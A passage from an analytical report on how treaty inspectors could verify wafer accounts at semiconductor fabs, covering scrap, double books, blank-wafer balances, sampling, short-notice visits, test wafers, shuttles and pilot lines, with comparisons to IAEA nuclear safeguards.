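At Leachman's rates, a product with 80 mask layers could take from 64 days in one of the best fabs to 120 days at the slow end of the average range. The model fab's expected WIP would be about 105,000 wafers at 64 days and 197,000 at 120. Cycle time also changes within a single fab. Most of the variation comes from waiting, which gets longer as the fab gets busier, and a new process speeds up as it matures. The article's author says in a comment that each fab's target cycle time is proprietary.

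Newer figures also vary widely. van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises to make 2 nm wafers in 50 days, compared with a typical 120. For urgent "hot lots", which go ahead of other work, it promises 15 days. Both promises are targets for a fab that was due to begin mass production in 2027.

Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually, whereas other fabs also use machines that treat many wafers at once. In slides, Ishimaru of Rapidus supports this approach with a simulation from a paper from 2000, which also found a benefit from smaller lots.

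If Rapidus succeeds in shortening cycle times, inspectors will have to count more often. At the model fab, a wafer started just after one quarterly count is still on the line, or has only just finished, at the next count. A 15-day hot lot could start after one count and leave the fab more than two months before the next, so both counts would miss it. Thirteen such lots would yield enough chips to fill the hidden data center described earlier. To be sure of catching every undeclared lot on the line, an inspector would have to count at intervals shorter than the fastest possible cycle time.

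An inspector with access to the fab could also measure its cycle time. Little and Graves suggest marking a group of new items and following only those until the last one leaves, which works even if the factory is full of other items and is not in a steady state. At the model fab, one week's releases would be a group of about 467 lots, or 11,670 wafers. Their cycle time may differ from that of the WIP on the day of a count, because that WIP consists of lots released over three months, some of which may have moved faster or slower.

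### Good wafers recorded as scrap

The operator could also declare every wafer start truthfully and lie about what happened to some of the wafers. Suppose it reports 6,000 wafers scrapped in the quarter instead of 4,500, and 144,000 finished instead of 145,500. Reported scrap rises from 3% to 4% of starts, but the two entries still add up to 150,000, so the inventory difference is zero.

The operator now has 1,500 wafers that officially no longer exist. They carry 94,500 candidate dies, 63 per wafer. If 31 dies on each wafer work, the operator gets 46,500 chips, more than four times what the hidden data center needs.

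The timing of the false entries matters. If the operator spreads them along the line, as real losses are, each wafer stays on the line for another 45 days on average after it is recorded as destroyed. About 750 wafers would then be on the line at any time without appearing in the books. A full count could find them, but Little's law would not help much, since 750 wafers correspond to less than half a day of cycle time.

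The operator could instead wait until the wafers were finished, record them as failures at the last inspection and remove them the same day. No extra wafers would be on the line, but the scrap records would show 1,500 failures at the last inspection. If the product has 80 mask layers, the fab's genuine losses average only about 56 wafers per layer in a quarter. An inspector would notice the difference from scrap figures for each step, but not from the total alone. The operator might still have a plausible explanation for the failures, which the inspector could test only by examining the scrapped wafers.

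It is hard to tell from the total alone whether 4% is too much, because line yield, the share of started wafers that reach the end unscrapped, depends on the product. A fab with a line yield of 97% over 80 layers loses about one wafer in 2,600 at each layer. At that rate, a 100-layer product would have a scrap rate of 3.7%, so an honest change of product could account for most of the extra percentage point.

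A sudden increase in scrap would be easier to question, but honest fabs have those too, because one fault can ruin many wafers together. A contaminated chemical that spoiled a single day's releases would destroy about 1,670 wafers. An extra 1,500 in a quarter would be extraordinary only if each wafer had a small, independent risk of being scrapped, because chance alone would then change the model fab's quarterly scrap by about 70. An operator that planned ahead could also avoid any increase by reporting 4% scrap from the first inspected quarter onward.

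### A second set of books

An operator that controls all the records can remove a secret product from every line of the account. Suppose it produces 1% more than it declares and keeps one set of books for itself and another for the inspector:

| Entry | Actual | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Opening WIP | 149,228 | 147,750 |
| Wafers started | 151,500 | 150,000 |
| Wafers finished | 146,955 | 145,500 |
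| Wafers scrapped | 4,545 | 4,500 |
| Closing WIP | 149,228 | 147,750 |
| Inventory difference | 0 | 0 |
| WIP expected from Little's law | 149,228 | 147,750 |

Both sets of books balance, have a scrap rate of 3%, and agree with Little's law at a cycle time of 90 days. An inspector could not tell from the declared figures alone that they are false, because they describe a fab that could exist. The inspector would have to find the additional 1,478 wafers on the line, or some trace of them outside the operator's records.

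### Checking starts against blank wafers

The fab's revenue is one outside source. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated how many wafers TSMC ships on its 3 nm process by dividing the company's reported revenue from that process by an assumed price per wafer. For the first quarter of 2025 it estimated 244,000 wafers, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated 215,000, a gap of 13%. By the fourth quarter the gap had narrowed to 4%. Estimates this far apart can't reveal a diversion of 1%, and wafers taken by a government might generate no reported revenue.

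The silicon supplier's records of blank wafers sold are more promising. The inspector could draw up a second balance for the store of blanks:

opening blanks + deliveries + reclaimed wafers − closing blanks = blanks issued

The blanks issued should equal the product starts plus the wafers used for tests. Suppose the model fab uses 30,000 test wafers in the quarter, half of them new and half reclaimed (stripped of old films and polished for reuse). It then needs 165,000 new blanks, and if its stock of blanks doesn't change, its suppliers' records should show 165,000 delivered. If the fab secretly started 1,500 more wafers, deliveries would rise to 166,500.

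The operator could get around this by running 1,500 more of its tests on reclaimed wafers while telling the inspector that it had used new ones. That would free 1,500 new blanks for secret production, and deliveries would remain at 165,000. To rule this out, the inspector would need records of every wafer that the fab or an outside company reclaimed, and of how often each one returned to the line.

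The number of blanks issued also doesn't show what happened to them. FabTime repeats a story, which it calls "probably highly exaggerated", about a fab that judged performance by wafers started. A large number of blank wafers eventually turned up above the ceiling tiles, all of which the fab had counted as starts. A wafer account would show these as a shortfall, because the books would list them as on the line and the inspector would not find them there.

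Changes in the stock of blanks can easily be larger than the diversion. The model fab uses about 1,830 new blanks a day for products and tests. If it raised its stock from 30 days' supply to 40, it would buy about 18,300 extra wafers, roughly twelve times the 1,500 that the inspector is looking for. Delivery figures are therefore useful to the inspector only alongside a count of the blanks in the store.

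An operator could also buy blanks before inspections begin and store them elsewhere. A stockpile of 18,000, less than eleven days of normal starts, would supply secret production at 1% of the normal rate for three years. The supplier's current records would show nothing unusual, so the inspector would have to obtain sales records from before the agreement and ask where those wafers went.

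## A stock-take while the fab keeps running

The balance needs a closing stock that someone has checked against the wafers themselves. At the model fab, this means checking 147,750 unfinished wafers, enough to fill 5,910 carriers of 25. The real number would be a little higher because scrap and splits leave some carriers partly empty.

Counting that many objects is not especially hard. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*, the proceedings of a 1983 course, describes stock-takes at a plant that made uranium reactor fuel. Staff counted 20,000 to 25,000 items in two or three days, working in pairs of one person from the department that looked after the material and one from outside it. But the plant cleaned out its equipment beforehand, stopped movements in each area during the count, and scheduled the work just before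 a weekend or another normal break in production.

Advanced fabs usually run day and night. The model fab would lose about 1,617 finished wafers for each day it stood still. Some unfinished wafers would spoil, because certain steps have to follow one another within hours. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear agreements were under pressure to limit disruption and cost. A treaty that closed every fab for three days each quarter would probably meet resistance for the same reasons.

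But the inspector doesn't have to count everything. At civilian nuclear plants, the operator takes the inventory and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify it. A fab could produce its inventory list from its MES at any moment. The inspector would then test whether the listed wafers exist and whether the fab holds any others. If the list passed both tests, its total would become the closing stock.

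### Where the wafers are

Most lots in a fab are waiting for a machine, in automated storage racks or on shelves that hang below the ceiling. Vehicles on overhead rails move their FOUPs. At a machine, the FOUP sits on a load port, a docking shelf where its door opens and a robot takes out the wafers, so it may contain all of its lot, part of it or nothing. Many machines process wafers one at a time, but a furnace can hold a hundred or more, from several lots, for hours.

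Wafers that have finished the line are in the test area or the store. The 11,500 wafers in the store at the end of the quarter would fill another 460 carriers, which the inspector would also need to check.

Suppose each lot goes through 600 steps in its 90 days in the fab. Each lot then completes a step every 3.6 hours on average, and the whole fab completes about 27 steps a minute, so a list of every lot's location would be out of date before anyone could read it. The list of which lots are in the fab changes much more slowly, because the model fab starts about 33 lots and finishes about 32 in 12 hours.

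### Freezing the list

The inspector can therefore work from a fixed list while the wafers keep moving. At an agreed minute, say 02:00, the fab saves a file with every lot's number, carrier, wafer codes, product, last completed step and location. It hands over the file before the inspector chooses which lots to check. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, IAEA inspections at the fuel plant followed the same order, with the operator committing to a book figure before the physical verification.

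Cut-off rules then decide which side of 02:00 each wafer belongs to, so that the inspector counts it exactly once:

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| FOUP in storage or on a vehicle at 02:00 | In stock; the inspector uses the transport records to find it |
| Lot partly inside a machine at 02:00 | In stock; the inspector checks it when all its wafers are back in a FOUP |
| Lot released at 01:58 | In stock, and part of this quarter's starts |
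| Lot released at 02:03 | Not in stock; it belongs to next quarter's starts |
| Lot finished at 01:55 | Part of the finished stock, not of the WIP |
| Wafer breaks at 02:10 | In stock; the inspector asks to see the pieces |

Wafers inside machines are the hardest case, and nuclear reactors offer a partial precedent. Some reactors run for a calendar year without refueling. The IAEA then leaves the fuel in the core, which has been under seal since the previous verification, and relies on the operator's list until the core next opens. A fab's machines release their wafers within minutes or hours, so the wait is much shorter.

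However, a machine in normal use has no seal. If the inspector asked for a lot that had secretly left the fab, the operator could claim it was in a furnace and use the next few hours to prepare a substitute. To rule this out, the inspector would need the furnace's log from before 02:00, and a person or camera watching its load ports until the wafers came out.

### How many carriers to check

The inspector picks lots from the list at random, and the fab brings each one to a sorter, which reads the code on each wafer. Because anyone with a laser marker can copy a code, the inspector should also examine some of the wafers under a microscope. A wafer that is supposedly two months into production should have the right product's pattern and the right number of layers, which a blank with a forged code would lack.

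How many lots to pick depends on how many might be missing. Let N be the number of lots on the list, d the number missing and n the number the inspector checks. The first missing lot escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all d terms together gives the chance that the inspector misses every one of them. We can simplify the product by putting the average denominator, N − (d − 1)/2, in every term. If β is the chance of missing them all, then

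β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Suppose that 59 of the 5,910 lots (1%) are missing and the inspector wants a 95% chance of discovering this, so β is 0.05. The first bracket is 0.0495 and the second is 5,881, so the inspector needs to sample about 291 lots. If only 10 lots are missing, the brackets are 0.2589 and 5,905.5, and the sample grows to about 1,529 lots.

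| Lots missing | Sample for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 69 | 225 | 291 |
| 13 | 307 | 958 | 1,215 |
| 10 | 395 | 1,215 | 1,529 |
| 1 | 2,955 | 5,319 | 5,615 |

The 13 lots in the second row are how many it would take to fill the hidden data center described earlier. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case, while the 1983 inspection plan for the fuel plant used 95%.

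Suppose fetching a carrier and reading its codes takes ten minutes, and the fab lends the inspector four sorters. A sample of 291 lots would take about 12 hours, and one of 1,215 about two days. Reading the whole line would take ten days. An inspector worried about 1% of the stock can work quickly, but one worried about 13 lots will occupy the sorters for much longer, unless they accept a lower chance of detection.

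These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a false lot after selecting it. The IAEA treats recognition as a separate probability. If the operator's substitutes passed inspection half the time, the chance that a sample of 291 lots would expose at least one of 59 false lots would fall from 95% to 77%.

An operator could also take single wafers instead of whole lots. If it removed one wafer from each of 323 lots, many more carriers would be affected, and an inspector who checked about 53 carriers would have a 95% chance of finding an empty slot. The removal would be harder to detect if the operator filled the slots with substitutes that only a microscope could expose. For the same 95% chance, the inspector would then need to sample about 1,360 carriers if they examined one wafer from each, or about 53 if they examined all 25. Both plans require examining nearly the same number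 of wafers, but the second disturbs far fewer lots. The IAEA calls sampling containers and then items within them "two-stage sampling."

### Following lots that move

During a 12-hour count the average lot completes more than three steps, so the inspector will find few of the selected lots where the list put them. Suppose the sample includes L200, which is at the final step at 02:00 but has gone to test by 09:00, when the inspector asks for it. The inspector reads its 18 wafer codes there and marks the lot as present on the line at 02:00. If a colleague checking finished stock also counted L200, its 18 wafers would appear twice.

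The fuel plant had a routine for sorting out such problems. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff listed the containers they could not find, those they found but had no record of, those with broken seals and those whose labels did not match the records. They then had to locate each missing item or find evidence of what had happened to it. A computer also searched for container numbers that appeared twice. A fab's inspector could search for repeated wafer codes to catch an operator showing the same wafers in two places.

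The plant also counted fuel rods by type and did not let a surplus of one type offset a shortage of another. A wafer account needs the same rule, because otherwise an extra lot of phone chips could hide the loss of a lot of AI chips.

### Lots that are not on the list

An inspector who samples lots from the list cannot detect a lot that isn't on it. An operator that secretly started an extra 500 wafers a month would have about 59 unlisted lots on the line, and the inspector could find and verify all 5,910 listed lots without discovering the others.

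The NRC's inspectors therefore checked in both directions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They chose entries in the records and looked for the items, to test whether the records were accurate, and chose items in the plant and looked for their entries, to test whether the records were complete. In a fab, inspectors would do the second test by choosing places at random, reading the codes of any wafers there and looking them up in the 02:00 list. Lots released since 02:00 would need a release record instead.

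Suppose the model fab has 8,000 places where a FOUP can stand, including racks, ceiling shelves, load ports and vehicles. If 59 of them hold unlisted lots, the inspector must check about 395 places, by the same formula, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An empty place counts as checked. A FOUP that the operator describes as empty, or as holding only test wafers, counts only after the inspector has looked inside.

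The calculation assumes that the hidden lots stay where they are. An overhead vehicle could move a hidden FOUP out of a rack just before the inspector reached it. The fuel plant prevented this by stopping movements in one area at a time while work continued in others. A fab could do the same on a smaller scale by locking one storage rack at a time for perhaps half an hour. The inspector should announce each rack only when ready to lock it. Because the operator controls the transport software, the inspector would also need to see that the vehicles had stopped serving the rack.

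The list of places could be incomplete. The operator would normally supply the floor plan, and hidden wafers could be in a room or cupboard that the plan leaves out. The fuel plant's teams walked through each area again after counting it, looking for containers without one of that day's numbered stickers. An inspector in a fab would also have to walk around and be free to open doors that are not on the route.

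### Keeping the scrap

A fab could book good wafers as scrap, and an inspector cannot count wafers that have already been destroyed. The simplest remedy is to keep all scrapped wafers in a locked store and count them as stock until an inspector has verified them and the fab has destroyed them.

If the model fab scrapped 4,500 wafers in a quarter and the inspector approved the destruction of 4,200, the other 300 would remain in the closing stock:

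147,750 + 150,000 − 145,500 − 4,200 − (147,750 + 300) = 0

A full quarter's scrap would fit into 180 carriers, or cheaper boxes of the same size, so storage should not be a serious obstacle.

Checking scrap is also efficient, because false entries make up a larger share of the scrap than of the whole line. In the earlier example, a quarter of the 6,000 scrap entries were false, so a random sample of 11 wafers would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If the operator hid 323 wafers among a year's scrap, sampling about 168 over the year would give the same chance. On the line, the inspector would have to check 1,215 carriers to detect that 13 lots were missing with the same confidence.

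The operator might fill the scrap store with worthless wafers that carry copied codes, so the inspector would compare each wafer's pattern with its scrap record. A wafer supposedly scrapped at the final inspection should have all the layers of the AI chip, and a reject from the phone line would have the wrong pattern. The inspector has to check this before anyone strips the wafer for reuse. A genuine AI wafer might still have been good when the fab scrapped it, but it can't supply a data center once someone has crushed it.

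Broken wafers are harder to verify. When wafer 13 of L200 shattered, its code may have survived on one piece, been split between two or been lost inside the machine. The inspector can count a piece with a readable code as a whole wafer. For the rest, the inspector could weigh the fragments. A 300 mm wafer of the usual thickness, 0.775 mm, weighs about 128 grams, so an operator that claims ten broken wafers should have nearly 1.3 kg of fragments. Weighing can reveal a shortfall, but the operator could hide it by adding broken test wafers. An unusual number of breakages without codes would be a reason to check the machines' own reports.

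Nuclear practice provides several models for this part of the account. The IAEA has a category called retained waste, for material that a plant can't recover for now but keeps in storage. This material comes off the plant's inventory but stays under safeguards. The fuel plant measured and sealed its drums of solid waste and listed them by row, so staff could check the seals at the next count without measuring the contents again. The plant also had to consult the IAEA before discarding more than a set amount of uranium in six months.

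A fab could seal boxes of verified scrap in the same way and give notice before crushing them, so that an inspector could attend. If it sends wafers to an outside company for reclaiming, the inspector should either verify them before they leave or also visit that company. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists inventing shipments to a separate recovery plant as one way to conceal a diversion of scrap, and the proposed safeguard is to check at the receiving end.

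### What a financial auditor checks

Chip makers' accounts already include the value of their WIP, and outside auditors test those accounts. A fab has little reason to stop and count by hand for daily work, because the MES updates its record whenever a lot moves, and staff would soon look for a lot that failed to arrive at its next machine. An auditor can check samples from a running record like this against the lots themselves. The auditor may also work in both directions, looking on the floor for lots picked from the record and looking in the record for lots picked from the floor.

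Auditors, though, check inventory for investors, who need a value that is close enough to the truth and might not care about an error of 59 lots in 5,910. Auditors also worry particularly about companies that claim stock they don't have, since this makes the company look richer, while a treaty inspector has to worry at least as much about stock that a company has and doesn't claim. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accountancy with financial accounting and inventory control, but warns of "vast differences" between the nuclear and financial systems. An inspector could reuse an auditor's knowledge of how a fab keeps its records, but would have to choose the samples independently and make them larger.

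### Declarations in advance and visits without much warning

An operator that knows the date of a count can prepare for it. It could move hidden lots out of the building the day before and put the books in order overnight. To prevent this at plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA developed the short notice random inspection. The operator regularly submits its operating data in "mailbox" declarations, almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive on random dates with little warning. The operator therefore has to commit to a description of the plant before it knows whether anyone will come to check.

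A fab could send such a declaration every hour by automatically exporting the stock list from its MES. But the hourly list would reveal how much the fab makes for each customer and how fast its lots move, which fabs regard as trade secrets. The fab could instead send only a digital fingerprint of each lot's record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The fab would keep the records and reveal only those the inspector selected, and the fingerprints would prove that it had not rewritten them. The inspector would need to store the fingerprints on a computer outside the operator's control, with a reliable clock.

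Advance declarations would also help against borrowing, in which two sites show inspectors the same material. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several plants at once or within a short period, and at fuel plants it may use short-notice visits instead. A company with two fabs could truck finished wafers from one to the other between counts. If both fabs had to declare the codes of the wafers they held at the same minute, an inspector could discover any wafer that appeared on both lists.

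Short notice is useful only if inspectors can get in quickly. At uranium enrichment plants that use gas centrifuges, the IAEA has an arrangement that lets inspectors reach the centrifuge halls at short notice while protecting sensitive technical information. A fab would similarly have to agree in advance on routes, cleanroom clothing and training, and on which screens and machines to cover.

The number of visits needed depends on how long hidden lots stay on the line. If a group of hidden lots takes 90 days to process, inspectors who come on 12 random days a year have a 97% chance of visiting at least once while it is on the line. For urgent lots that take 15 days, the chance is only 40%, and raising it to 95% would take about 72 visits a year. The overall chance of detection is lower, because inspectors who arrive at the right time still have to find the lots.

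The IAEA's plan allowed 100 to 120 inspector-days a year for the fuel plant. Twelve two-day visits to the model fab by four inspectors would take 96 inspector-days, and 72 such visits would take 576.

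## Engineering lots, pilot lines and shared test wafers

The quarterly balance excluded wafers that will never become products. A treaty could do the same, but someone would have to decide which wafers to exclude. Fabs run many kinds of wafer that no customer has ordered in volume. Some carry only a plain film, while others carry finished chips that work as well as any the fab sells.

| Kind of wafer | Purpose | Likely place in the books | Working chips? |
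|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Shows what a machine does to a wafer | Test-wafer stock | No |
| Dummy | Fills empty places in a furnace | Test-wafer stock | No |
| Reclaimed | Serves again as a test wafer after stripping and polishing | Test-wafer stock | No |
| Process trial | Tries a new setting | Split from a product lot | Usually |
| Qualification lot | Shows that a machine, process or design is ready | Engineering lot | Yes, if it succeeds |
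| Risk production | Fills early orders on an unproven process | Product lot | Yes, but fewer |
| Customer prototype | Gives a customer its first samples | Engineering lot or small order | Yes |
| Shuttle | Carries prototypes for several customers | One lot under a shuttle number | Yes, of several designs |

### Monitor, dummy and reclaimed wafers

A monitor wafer lets engineers measure particles, film thickness or etching rate without risking a product. Dummy wafers spread the heat evenly inside a furnace. *Pull system for control and dummy wafers* (Chen and Lee, 2003) describes how a fab uses a wafer to measure etching. The fab coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist, bakes it, etches it and strips off the resist, measuring the thickness before and after etching. The fab can repeat this until the wafer becomes too thin or too dirty, then moves it to a less demanding job, and most monitor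 wafers eventually become dummies.

These wafers hold no circuits, so they can't supply chips to a data center. But they take up machine time whenever the fab prepares or strips them, so, like rework, they would distort an estimate of production based on machine use.

Test wafers could also hide undeclared production. They have almost the same quality as production wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), an article from an industry group that worked on manufacturing costs. An operator could therefore build AI chips on wafers recorded as test wafers. At the time of the article, modern fabs moved product wafers automatically and tracked many of them individually, but handled test wafers by hand with minimal tracking. The article recommends giving every test wafer a permanent code and tracking it in the same software as product wafers. This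 was meant to save money on silicon, but an inspector would want the same tracking.

Reclaiming is a weak point in such a system, because polishing can remove the code. The article calls for the reclaim company to write the old code back in the same position, but if the old code is unreadable, the company may follow the chip maker's instructions instead. An operator could exploit this by reporting a readable code as unreadable, giving that wafer a new code and putting the old one on a hidden blank wafer.

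Outside reclaim companies keep their own records, but when a fab reclaims its own wafers, no outsider can confirm how many went back into use. There were 20 outside reclaim companies in 2017, down from 29 in 2008 (Chamness, *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, 2017). TSMC moved a significant part of its reclaiming in-house in 2015.

### How much of a fab's work is not for sale

Chen and Lee cite an estimate that a fab starts between 0.1 and 3 test wafers for every product wafer. Test wafers would then make up 9% to 75% of all wafer starts. Each month, the model fab would start between 5,000 and 150,000 test wafers in addition to its 50,000 product wafers. The 30,000 test wafers a quarter assumed earlier amount to 0.2 per product wafer, near the low end of the range.

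The estimate is more than twenty years old, and fabs have since had good reason to economise. The use of new and reclaimed wafers also changes from year to year. In 2013 the volume of reclaimed wafers grew by 18% while shipments of new silicon hardly changed, and Chamness reports that many fabs had found ways to use fewer new test wafers. An inspector therefore couldn't apply a standard ratio to a particular fab.

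According to Chen and Lee, a fab that finishes 30,000 product wafers a month holds a stock of 30,000 or more test wafers. At the same ratio, the model fab would hold about 48,500, enough to fill 1,940 carriers. If the operator had labelled 13 lots of AI wafers as dummies, an inspector would have to open about 400 of these carriers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those lots. The inspector could usually recognise a wafer covered in circuits, but some test wafers go through part of the process before use, so a pattern alone would not prove the label false.

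The share is highest when a fab is new. *Minimizing The Risk Qualification Test Wafers Have On The Manufacturing Readiness* (Howe, 2001) studies an Intel fab in Hudson, Massachusetts, as it introduced a new process. It distinguishes test wafers used to qualify a newly installed machine from those used to keep a working machine within its limits. In a new fab, staff check each machine for safety and then for function, often with test wafers. The fab runs wafers through the whole process only after every machine has passed.

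Until then, all of the fab's starts are test wafers. A treaty that exempted a fixed percentage of starts would therefore need a special rule for new fabs and new processes. Inspectors also have the least experience of a fab's normal scrap and cycle time during this period.

### Trials, qualification lots and risk production

Engineers usually test a process change on a few wafers and compare them with wafers processed normally. The six wafers of L200-2 were such a trial. They carry the same AI chip as the rest of L200, and if the new setting is an improvement, more of their chips will work. If a treaty exempted process trials, an operator could remove product wafers from the account by calling a split an experiment.

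Qualification lots can also produce good chips. In Howe's account of a new Intel fab, the last check is a validation run, which succeeds only if it produces working chips. The fab makes complete wafers and counts the working microprocessors on each one.

*The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) gives an example from a customer's side. The chip reads signals from a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Shuttle runs had supplied only small quantities, but an "engineering run" of three wafers gave about 10,000 chips, an eighth as many as the roughly 80,000 made in the volume production that followed. An AI chip is much larger, so each wafer would yield far fewer, but an engineering lot could still supply a useful number.

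Engineering wafers may also move between sites. Intel operated several fabs with identical processes, so a wafer could start at one and finish at another. Its fabs shared the work of preparing test wafers for new sites. A wafer account would need to record unfinished wafers sent to and received from other fabs, and an inspector should check that each transfer appears in both fabs' books.

Risk production begins when a customer orders chips before the fab has finished qualifying the process, accepting that many may not work. By the yield formula given earlier, a process with half a defect per square centimetre yields about five working AI chips per wafer, compared with 31 on a mature process. If the model fab started 1,500 such wafers a month, it could still make 10,000 working chips within about 40 days of finishing the first wafers. These are commercial orders with poor yields, so a treaty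 has no good reason to exempt them.

### Shuttles

A full set of masks for an advanced chip is too expensive for a customer that needs only a few dozen samples, so several customers share masks and wafers on a run called a shuttle. TSMC ran 20 shuttles in 1999 (TSMC, 2000). Its *CyberShuttle* service now offers up to ten a month, on processes from 0.5 μm to 2 nm. Samsung plans 18 runs in 2027, seven of them at 2 nm and 4 nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans MPW Expansion to 2nm in 2027* (2026).

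Shuttles use few wafers. If each of TSMC's ten monthly runs took a full lot of 25, the total would be 250 wafers, or 0.5% of the model fab's starts and a much smaller share of TSMC's own.

Universities and research institutes can buy places on shuttles through Europractice, an EU-funded service. Its users submitted 753 designs to 14 foundries in 2025 (Europractice 2026), down from 813 designs in 2023 (Europractice 2024). A customer typically receives 20 to 50 chips and may pay only 5% to 10% of the cost of a dedicated run. Four universities made prototypes on TSMC's 7 nm process for the first time in 2025, so strict rules for advanced shuttles would affect academic research as well as companies.

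Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists the dates of each run and the number of the TSMC fab that will process it. These are the first runs of the year for five of the processes:

| Process | Runs listed for 2026 | Design handed over | Estimated shipment | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 1 (later runs not yet announced) | 7 April | 6 August | 121 |
| 16 nm | 6 | 2 February | 1 May | 88 |
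| 22 nm | 8 | 3 March | 30 May | 88 |
| 28 nm | 8 | 3 February | 26 April | 82 |
| 65 nm | 7 | 10 March | 22 May | 73 |

The intervals include making the masks and cutting the wafers, so the shuttle lots should spend less time than this on the line. An inspector could use the dates to roughly check the cycle times a fab declares. The inspector would also know from the schedule about a run well in advance. Customers had to reserve a place on the April 7 nm shuttle by 23 December, 15 weeks before they handed over their designs.

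### Why a shuttle needs entries for each die

A wafer ledger normally assigns one product to each lot, but a shuttle lot contains many products, which go to different owners after the wafers are cut up. The Japanese foundry USJC, for example, delivers 60 dies from each wafer to a customer of its 55 nm and 40 nm shuttles.

A lithography machine prints a wafer as a series of rectangular exposures, normally up to 26 mm by 33 mm each. The formula for dies per wafer gives about 60 exposures of that size on a 300 mm wafer. USJC's figure is therefore consistent with each exposure containing one copy of every customer's design.

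Suppose the model fab runs a shuttle of 12 wafers with ten designs, one of which is a 400-square-millimetre AI chip. Each wafer holds 60 copies of every design, so the 12 wafers hold 720 copies of the AI chip, of which the customer ordered only 40. The wafer account would show 12 wafers started and finished, but not the 680 extra AI chips on them.

An account for each design could follow the surplus. Suppose the fab cuts nine of the wafers and keeps three whole:

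| AI chip on the shuttle | Dies |
|---|---|
| Printed on 12 wafers | 720 |
| Minus sent to the customer | 40 |
| Minus destroyed after cutting | 500 |
| Minus kept on three uncut wafers | 180 |
| Difference | 0 |

Each die would need an entry with its wafer code, position, design and what happened to it. The fab already maps the dies when it tests a wafer, so it could add the other details to that map. Ten designs on 12 wafers would take 7,200 entries, which is manageable. The model fab's ordinary production is over three million candidate dies a month, but each of those wafers carries only one product, so counting the wafers is enough.

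The inspector would need the mask layout to confirm that the list of designs was complete, because a foundry's customer list may not show every design. Europractice buys standard blocks of space on some shuttles and resells them in smaller pieces, so one reservation can cover several users. In its guidelines for TSMC runs, Europractice tells customers to submit all the designs in a reservation as a single file and to put a marker beside those that differ.

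Customers would probably object to giving an inspector their layouts. The fab could instead identify each design by a code number, its area and whether it contains AI circuits, and let the inspector check a few under a microscope. Size alone would expose the crudest deception, which is to call a wafer of 814 mm² AI chips a "shuttle". That chip would fill 95% of an exposure, leaving almost no room for anyone else's design.

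An inspector should also record where each set of masks for AI chips goes after a prototype run, since the masks remain usable after the prototypes have left. Europractice also offers prototype runs for a single customer, which put several layers on each mask to save money and yield a few hundred chips. If the chips work, the customer can use the same masks for low-volume production under certain conditions. The foundries that offer these runs through Europractice use older processes, but masks for advanced processes could be reused in the same way.

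### Pilot lines

A pilot line is a small fab for developing processes before mass production, and it may also make wafers for outside customers. In 2021 the Belgian research centre imec offered a private lot of twelve 200 mm wafers for about €270,000, with a lead time of around 19 weeks. The wafers were for gallium nitride power electronics, so they presented no risk of undeclared AI chips.

Other pilot lines deserve more attention. Europractice now lists design kits from imec's NanoIC project for a 2 nm process and for A14, the generation after it. A design kit contains the rules and models engineers need to design a chip, so the list doesn't show how many wafers the line can make. Even a slow line could matter over time. A line that ran one 12-wafer lot of 300 mm wafers of AI chips every two weeks, with 31 working chips per wafer, would make 10,000 chips in about a year. At an early-stage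 yield of five chips per wafer, that would take more than six years.

A pilot line may also work on wafers from another fab. CEA-Leti, a French research centre, offers a platform for adding a new kind of memory to chips made on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, and 39 of the designs that Europractice counted in 2025 used it. If a foundry sends part-finished wafers to a research centre to have memory added, both accounts should record the transfer.

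### Four possible treaty rules

If engineering lots make up 3% of the model fab's starts, they use 1,500 wafers a month. If those wafers carry the 814 mm² chip, they hold about 94,500 candidate dies, as many as the good wafers booked as scrap in the earlier example. At a mature yield, 46,500 working chips would be left out of the account every month, rather than once a quarter as in that example.

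The most thorough rule would count every wafer, including test wafers. This would take engineers little time, since most of these lots already have records in the MES, although the fab would have to track its test wafers more carefully than some fabs have in the past. Confidentiality is a bigger concern, because a rival could use a dated list of engineering lots to guess which steps are causing trouble and when a new process will be ready. The inspector doesn't need recipes or measurements, so the list could be limited to wafer codes, dates, locations and whether each wafer has circuits. A complete count would show that prototypes existed, but it would not stop anyone from putting them into a data center.

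A second option is to exempt engineering wafers up to a ceiling. This would be cheap and would keep experiments private, but the operator could use the whole allowance for undeclared chips:

| Exempt share of starts | Wafers a year | Working chips at 31 per wafer | Working chips at 5 per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18,000 | 558,000 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 186,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 18,600 | 3,000 |
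| 0.05% | 300 | 9,300 | 1,500 |

The exemption would have to be capped at about one lot a month to keep the yearly total below 10,000 chips at a mature yield. The model fab runs 60 engineering lots a month under the 3% assumption, so an exemption that small would hardly help it. Exemptions would also add up across fabs, so a country with ten fabs could make ten times as many chips.

Nuclear safeguards allow only small exemptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in their peaceful activities (IAEA, 2002). Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, the model for these safeguards agreements, lets a state request exemptions, but the country's total exempt plutonium and enriched uranium may never exceed one kilogram, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. Larger limits apply to natural uranium, depleted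 uranium and thorium. Paragraph 36 separately exempts gram quantities in instruments. Under paragraph 38, safeguards must apply again if the state wants to process or store exempt material with safeguarded material.

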